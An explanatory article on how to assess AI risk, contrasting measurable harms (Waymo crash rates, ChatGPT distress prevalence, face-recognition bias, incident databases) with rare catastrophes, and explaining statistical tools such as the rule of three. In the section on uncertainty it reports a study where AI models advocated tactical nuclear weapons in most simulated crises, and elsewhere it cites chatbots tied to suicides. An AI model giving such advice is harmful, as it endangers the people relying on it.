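# Assessing AI risk: frequent, measured harms and rare catastrophes

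## What a risk assessment has to estimate

AI risk assessment means estimating what harms AI systems could cause, how likely each one is, and how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers of the most advanced models to carry out such assessments but leave most of the method open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

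An assessment of AI risk has to cover two kinds of harm, and the evidence for them is very different. Analysts can measure how often self-driving cars crash by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven. These crashes are an *established harm*, meaning a harm from AI that already occurs often enough for analysts to measure its rate. An AI-assisted pandemic, which has never happened, is a *catastrophic scenario*, meaning a possible event with very large losses that has happened too rarely, if at all, for analysts to measure its rate.

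### Hazard, exposure, probability and severity

A hazard is a source of danger. Risk also includes the likelihood that the danger causes a loss. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard illustration. The ocean is a hazard, and a person crossing it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on a liner runs a small one. The liner is a safeguard, and adding more safeguards reduces the risk, though never to zero.

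Most published measurements of AI systems concern the hazard, such as a model's capability to write working attack code. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk. The size of the risk also depends on what attackers do, which targets they choose and how the attack leads to harm.

Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could occur, such as miles driven, users per week or reactor-years. Dividing the number of harms by exposure gives a rate, and the number means little without it. Forty crashes in a year would be alarming for a fleet that drove 100,000 miles and unremarkable for one that drove 100 million.

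Probability is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated exposure. Severity is the size of the loss if it does, in money, injuries or deaths. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the two, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording.

"Combination" leaves open how to combine them. The usual way is to multiply each outcome's probability by its loss and add up the results:

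Expected loss = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome in a given year and d is the loss it causes, so the result is in dollars or euros per year, as TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains. Expected loss is one of at least five definitions of risk listed by Aven (2010). Kaplan and Garrick considered it misleading. They defined a risk as the full set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same three questions to define risk in its entry *Risk*.

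### Two hazards with the same expected loss

Suppose a million people use an AI service, and each of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of losing $10,000 through it, to fraud for instance. Suppose also that one person's loss has no bearing on another's. On average 1,000 people lose money each year, and the expected loss is $10 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically strays from the average, is

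$10,000 × √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $316,000.

So in about 19 years out of 20 the total falls between $9.4 million and $10.6 million.

A single event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and a loss of $10 billion also has an expected annual loss of $10 million. But the standard deviation is $10 billion × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about $316 million, a thousand times larger than before. No year costs $10 million, because the loss is $10 billion in about one year in 1,000 and zero in the rest.

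| | Many small losses | One large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | about $316,000 | about $316 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | effectively zero | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year costing over $20 million | effectively zero | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten years with no loss | effectively zero | 99.0% |
| The same, if the true probability is ten times higher | effectively zero | 90.4% |

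Most obviously, the expected loss leaves out the spread of possible losses. Kaplan and Garrick recommend drawing a risk curve, which plots the chance of losing at least a given amount. For the fraud, the curve stays near 100% up to about $9 million and then drops almost to zero. For the single event, it stays at 0.1% up to $10 billion. The two curves cross, so which risk is larger depends on a judgment about how much worse a very large loss is than many small ones.

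Expected loss also leaves out reversibility. It is a long-run average, so it describes what people will pay only if they can keep going long enough for losses to average out. An insurer could cover the fraud for about $10 per user plus a margin and compensate every victim in full. But a company with $1 billion in assets that caused the $10 billion loss would go bankrupt with most of the damage unpaid. If the loss consisted of deaths, or of something else nobody can restore, the 999 years without such a loss would not make up for it.

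The two hazards also differ in how quickly experience would expose a mistake. If the true probability were 1 in 100 in both cases, ten times the estimate, the fraud would produce about 27 victims a day instead of three, and the company would know within the week. The single event would still have a 90.4% chance of not happening in ten years, compared with 99.0% if the original estimate were right. A decade without an accident would therefore hardly help to show which probability was correct. Kaplan (1997) makes the same point in *The Words of Risk Analysis* with laboratory animals. If a hundred mice receive a dose and none falls ill, the experimenter learns that the rate of illness is not high, but has no idea how low it is.

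### Common causes and heavy tails

The fraud calculation was based on the assumption that users lose money independently of each other. If they all rely on the same AI model, one bad update or successful attack could harm many of them on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts or systems at once. The NRC's longer glossary of risk terms lists shared manufacturers, environments and maintenance as typical sources. The NRC also warns against confusing this with common-mode failure, in which parts fail in the same way.

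In the extreme case, either every user loses $10,000 or none does. With a million users, the total loss is then either $10 billion or nothing, so the first hazard has become the second. Even a correlation of 0.001 between any two users' losses raises the standard deviation of the total from $316,000 to about $10 million, without changing the expected loss. Analysts seldom know such correlations. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models treat their inputs, such as the success rates of successive steps in an attack, as independent, and that the modellers rarely have grounds for doing so. Part of the difficulty is the number of pairs to consider, which rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs.

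Losses can also have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. For example, if the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars falls in proportion to x to the power of −1.2, then in the long run the largest 1% of events account for about 46% of the money lost, and the largest 10% for about 68%. A short record of such events will usually be missing the largest ones, so its average loss will usually be too low, and this can happen even with hundreds of cases.

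Established harms and catastrophic scenarios are two ends of a scale. Fraud against individual account holders is near the established end. A cyberattack that closes a city's hospitals for a week is somewhere in the middle, with a few comparable cases to study but too few to estimate a reliable rate.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The "1 in 1,000" in the fraud example is a frequency, which is how often an event occurs per unit of exposure, estimated by counting. The "1 in 1,000" in the $10 billion example is a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is in a case where nothing can be counted. People have argued for some two centuries over which of these is the real meaning of "probability". Kaplan and Garrick held that both sides were right and were talking about different things.

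They linked the two using a basket of mixed lottery coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have in drawing a number no higher than 632. Counting coupons sets the scale, which people can then apply to one-time events, such as a horse race or an accident that has never happened.

Kaplan considered a third option the most useful. An analyst can imagine repeating the situation many times, accept that there is some true frequency, and state how strongly the evidence supports each possible value. The result is a probability distribution over frequencies, which includes information that a single figure would leave out. Suppose two assessors consider the $10 billion event. One is sure that the yearly rate is 1 in 1,000. The other is 90% confident that the event is impossible and gives a 10% chance to a rate of 1 in 100. Both estimate next year's probability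 at 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss at $10 million. If the event then happens, the first assessor still expects a loss of $10 million a year, while the second now knows that the event is possible and expects $100 million.

A degree of belief can be more than an opinion. Kaplan and Garrick followed the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two ideal reasoners with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probability. The reasoners would use Bayes' theorem, which determines how far new evidence should shift a prior estimate. This approach works best when much of the relevant information is available, as with a turbine that has run for years in dozens of similar power plants. Two people assessing a new kind of AI system share far less information, so their estimates will depend heavily on their starting assumptions.

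### Random variation and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to separate two sources of uncertainty. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and want to estimate the chance of rolling a star. The chance is 1 in 6 if the three hidden faces are all blank and 4 in 6 if they are all stars. Going by the faces you have seen, you might guess 1 in 3. One source of uncertainty is the roll itself, which is random and can't be predicted however much you study the die. The other is what is on the hidden faces, which you could find out by turning the die over.

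Specialists call random variation *aleatory* uncertainty and ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) class uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model. The boundary therefore depends partly on the modeller, and most real problems contain some of each. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe the example of an engineer designing a tall building. Wind is random, but the engineer also knows the pattern of gusts only from a limited set of past measurements.

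How much of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance varies with the harm. Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so Lohn considers ordinary probability methods often suitable there. He thinks ignorance dominates for AI catastrophes, and he would have experts report measures called belief and plausibility as well as a probability. He cites a study in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. More simulations would make that frequency more precise, but they would not show how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice. Touzet and colleagues add that the way modern AI models are built makes them hard to predict. Developers fit billions of internal values to data instead of assembling parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint from which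 to predict how a model will behave in a new setting.

Analysts know least about scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of early nuclear risk studies complained that a list of possible accidents is always incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts can add a category called "other" and estimate its probability as they would for any category, using the fact that no such accident has yet occurred in all the years of operation. This argument is somewhat persuasive for reactors, which accumulate years of operation, but less so for AI models that are months old, used for almost anything, and soon replaced by models with different abilities.

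### The dispute over acting before there is a count

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what policy should be based on. Some think it should be based on measurable harms, which have real, identifiable victims. People who dislike a count can still check it, and a regulator can see whether it falls after a new rule. They argue that the estimated loss from an unmeasured catastrophe can't be checked this way, so an advocate can justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough loss. They add that this takes some money and attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now.

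Others hold that waiting for measurement is unsafe when the first event may be irreversible. Estimating a rate requires several events, so a society that insists on having a rate before it acts must suffer those events first. They can also point out that incident counts are less reliable than they look. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop worried about selective reporting in AI incident data, and that it is often hard to tell how much of an incident was due to the AI system and how much to the people using it.

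Kaplan and Garrick argued that gaps in knowledge are not in themselves a reason to reject a technology, because the alternatives have unknown risks too. By the same reasoning, the gaps are not a reason to carry on as before.

Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence short of the disaster itself can narrow the range of believable probabilities. Without such evidence, the range is wide. Ten years without the $10 billion event are nearly as likely if its yearly probability is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000. Based on expected loss alone, eliminating the hazard would be worth up to $100 million a year at the first probability and $100,000 at the second.

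## Counts of harm from systems in use

Driverless taxis are one of the few uses of AI for which the public can see both the harms and how much the system is used. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes data on its crashes and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 0.01 per million miles for Waymo, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21.

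These rates come from very different numbers of crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, and only three serious ones, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crashes are easier to count than those of human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including many that a human driver would not report. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Nobody has a comparable record of such minor crashes between human drivers, so Waymo focuses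 on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

Waymo calculates the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because its own figures count each Waymo car that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

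The next step is to adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair human benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Waymo does this calculation with small areas of the map, weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

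The last step corrects for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage there, since human drivers are likely to leave more of those crashes unreported than Waymo does.

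Waymo's injury rate is 90% lower than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. Most of that difference comes from the benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.56 respectively.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Waymo computes 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events with a constant average rate. The method finds the range of true averages that fit the observed count. With three serious crashes, the lower end is 0.62, because an average of 0.62 would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 8.77, because that average would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The upper end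 is 14 times the lower, but it is still far below the human rate of 0.21. For injury crashes, the larger count gives a much narrower range, from about 0.58 to 0.78.

The interval for the percentage reduction uses another method, Clopper–Pearson. If Waymo's cars and human drivers crashed at the same rate, Waymo's share of all the crashes would match its share of all the miles. The method gives the range of crash shares that fit the data, and the analyst converts these into a ratio of the two rates. The human benchmark includes so many crashes that nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's data. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly changes the interval. For serious crashes, the interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

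These intervals cover chance variation in the number of crashes but not errors in the benchmark. Waymo notes that it has no straightforward way to put an interval around the 32% correction, which combines several sources, and that the true figure may differ between cities. But the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

It is also questionable to assume a constant crash rate when the software keeps changing. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that it tests every major update rigorously, and that splitting the mileage by software version would leave too little data for each one. Both points are reasonable. Past miles are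 evidence about the next version only if the versions are similar, and a bad update would reach many cars at once, which is the common-cause failure described earlier. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections. Waymo also issued a recall that month because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses.

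### The insurers' comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% met this test. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

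| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Main outcome | crashes with an injury | crashes people would report to police |
| All cities | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

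For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The estimates for San Francisco differ much more, perhaps partly because they cover different years and the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. The Austin result is weak evidence either way, because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in the city.

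The 68% also depends on how the researchers read the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written standard to the same federal reports. It classed 26.8% of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, against 21.6% for the IIHS team on a matching set. If the count of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 60%. But Jang found that the model tended to adopt the framing of the descriptions, which the operators write. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, yet the model classed it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

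IIHS did its analysis independently, but the crash reports and mileage it used came from Waymo. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed, and ten involving Zoox, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Teoh and colleagues add that sorting reports by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

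### Disputes about the comparison

Some critics don't think outsiders have enough data. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lack the raw data. But Waymo offers downloads of its mileage, its list of crashes and the benchmark calculations. The journalist Timothy Lee, asked about Liu's complaint for The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash statistics. He agreed that it would be better if outsiders repeated some of the analyses that only Waymo's researchers have done.

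Others object that the average human driver is too easy to beat. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. Koopman would compare the cars with a careful and competent driver. Waymo has used a model of a sober, always attentive driver to test collision avoidance, but it can't turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A city that wants to know whether replacing today's taxis would reduce injuries needs to know about today's drivers, while a regulator setting a minimum standard may want to ask for more.

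*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. It reports 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Newer vehicles therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage. The insurer Swiss Re did the study in collaboration with Waymo, so it was not independent.

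Empty cars may explain more of it, because around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, which leaves fewer people on board to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside raised the 28% to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags go off even in an empty car, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% below the benchmark. Empty seats probably make crashes less harmful, but they can't account for the lower rate of airbag crashes.

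Some remaining objections concern how far the results apply. Liu notes that most of the driving has been on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo excludes freeways from both sides of its comparison, so the result is fair for city streets but can't be extended to faster roads. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants to know how often remote staff step in. If they often do, the crash rate reflects how the cars and staff perform together. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

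Koopman also argues that people should judge road safety by deaths per resident, since cheap and pleasant taxis could increase total driving. At Waymo's reported rates, injury crashes would increase overall only if fewer than about 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replaced miles driven by people. Trips that replace walking or public transport would count as additional driving.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

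When exposure is very large, a low rate can still mean many people. In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to

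800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people, and

800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people.

Adding these figures together would count some people twice, because one person can show both kinds of signs. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would also overstate the yearly total, since many of the same people will appear week after week.

Both figures are estimates of prevalence, meaning how many people in a group show a condition during some period. They don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone may have been planning suicide long before opening the app, and may have opened it to look for help. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that 1.4% of American adults, about 3.7 million people, had made a suicide plan in the year before its 2023 survey. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. (The 1.4% covers a year and the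 0.15% a week, so the lower figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are at less risk.)

Measuring harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT made things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people and better for 2%, harming 12,000 and helping 24,000. If those percentages were reversed, OpenAI's estimate would still be 0.15%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow people after their conversations and compare them with similar people who had used a different version of the chatbot or none.

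The figures are uncertain even as estimates of prevalence. A detection system that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users would produce about 400,000 false positives, a third of the 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect because these conversations are rare.

OpenAI also tested how ChatGPT responds, which is closer to measuring harm. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than 9%, and applying 9% to 1.2 million people would not give a reliable estimate of how many get a bad response each week. A response can also fall short of the company's standards without injuring anyone, or meet them and still do harm.

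A lawsuit can provide strong evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, records a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product-liability suits against OpenAI. Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths, since most people with a similar experience never sue.

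### Averages can hide who is harmed

Face recognition shows how much an overall error rate can leave out. When police search a database for the face of an unknown suspect who isn't in it, the correct result is no match. If the search returns someone anyway, that is a false positive, and an innocent person may become a suspect.

The largest study of how these errors vary is still *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published in 2019 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ran 189 algorithms on some 18 million photographs of about 8 million people. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positives were often between 10 and 100 times as common for some groups as for others. With high-quality photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people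 from Eastern Europe. Misses, where the algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less between groups. The results also differed greatly between algorithms, so one product's error rates are not a reliable indication of another's.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory has since tested the tool that British police use to search the Police National Database. In results published in December 2025, the false-positive rate at one of the tool's lower match thresholds was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

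Suppose that 80% of searches are for white people, 10% for Asian people and 10% for Black people. The average false-positive rate is then

0.8 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 5.5% ≈ 1%.

This average, which a police force might consider tolerable if it knew no other figure, is 25 times the rate for white people and about a tenth of the rate for Black women. It would also change if the police used the same software to search for different people. The number of people harmed depends on exposure as well as on the error rate, so groups that the police search for more often bear more of the errors even at the same error rate.

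Error rates for face recognition also depend on the match threshold, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used in the test. A higher threshold requires a closer resemblance, which reduces false positives but misses more real matches. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, and that the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads.

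Waymo's average also combines different results, although the differences are much smaller. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions.

### Incident databases

Most AI systems have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage. Instead, the public has databases that collect reports of AI failures, mainly from the news. These databases are growing quickly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to figures from the insurer Allianz in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026).

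Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in *Understanding AI risk* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that he estimated annual growth in cases of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the number of cases by 3.7 and the higher one by 11. Eling cautions that the growth also reflects reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, and he warns against treating his figures as actuarial estimates of loss.

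His caution is easier to see if the count is split into three factors:

Reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If use doubles, reports rise by 60%, and the share of harms reported stays the same, each use has become 20% less dangerous. If use grows by 20% and greater press interest raises the share of harms reported by half, reports rise by 80% even though each use is as dangerous as before. The databases record only the number of reports, which isn't enough to distinguish between these cases.

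Probably only a small share of incidents is reported, and that share varies with the kind of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record and pass it on. Whoever runs the database then has to pick up the report and decide that it fits. If half of all cases made it through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A harm has the best chance of being recorded if it is sudden and dramatic and the person harmed speaks English, has money and is willing to talk. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, suggests that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot are likely to be undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

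Reporting of harm can also rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that press interest in AI tends to grow with its use, which makes harm and use look more closely related than they are. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made the news. The paper suggests that this growing underreporting is probably the much stronger effect.

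Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the paper's sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and constant press coverage, so it could have more recorded incidents than its smaller competitors even if its products were safer per use.

Percentages within a database need similar care. In data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Eling found physical harm more than twice as often in incidents with no human oversight of the AI system as in those with full supervision. This may be because supervision prevents injuries, but it could equally be because the unsupervised systems include more cars and robots, which can injure people, while the supervised ones include more office software. Deciding between these explanations would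 require data on how much people use each kind of system, including when nothing goes wrong.

Researchers are trying to fill in the missing factors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines reports from the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, with estimates of how much people use each type of system. It corrects for the delay between an incident and its report, and uses Google search trends to help distinguish a real increase in harm from a burst of public attention. The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates of use, and the companies that run the systems have the best usage data. They also have complaints and bug reports that never reach a journalist. According to the AI Incident Database, the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from turning these into written records of harm, since a court could order them to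 hand the records over.

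## Testing for rare failures

Testing can find failures before a system harms anyone, but a test of reasonable length will probably miss one that is rare enough. A clean result shows only that the failure probability isn't high, as with the hundred healthy mice in Kaplan's example. A short calculation shows how high it could still be.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

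(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule works equally well for hours or miles. If failures do occur, the 3 rises to about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

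The rule works only if the trials resemble real use and the failure probability stays the same throughout. A thousand trials with nearly identical inputs may provide little more evidence than one.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

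3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test-driving, before selling the technology to the public, that it would cause fewer deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so for those a few million miles would be enough.

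Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, many of them with paying passengers on board. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but it doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 275 million miles must include no deaths in any crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. The death of a speeding driver who hit a driverless car waiting at a red light would count. Waymo has had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. One death in those crashes would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

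A zero-death test is also very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. So a death during the test is only weak evidence that the cars are worse than human drivers.

Koopman suggests restarting the mileage count after major software updates, which would make the test even harder. If a company drives 100 million miles a year and replaces its software every January, and only miles with the current version count, it can never get its upper bound below three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

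The figure of 1.09 covers every kind of vehicle on every American road, including motorcycles, whose death rate is more than 20 times the average. Waymo's comparison covers city streets but not freeways. If the human death rate on those streets were half the national average, Waymo would need about 550 million miles without a death.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20% of its true value. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer because deaths would be rarer.

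### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask for much lower failure rates. The usual limit for a failure that could destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from an overall target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

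By the rule of three, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way around this and found none. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and were concerned with software that controls aircraft. Such software doesn't wear out, and any fault is there from the start. But a fault causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, so failures are as unpredictable as the inputs. A flight-control program might process ten inputs a second. To have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

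One possible shortcut is a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to a program's falling failure rate as developers fix bugs and extends it to bugs nobody has found yet. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take over 300,000 years. Across six programs, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

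Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that seldom have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, days of testing can cover a very long working life for a system that receives one input a month. Butler and Finelli put the expected test time for the same ten-hour target at 16 days for such a system, compared with 1.1 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. Flight-control software also receives frequent inputs, so faster testing helps it much less.

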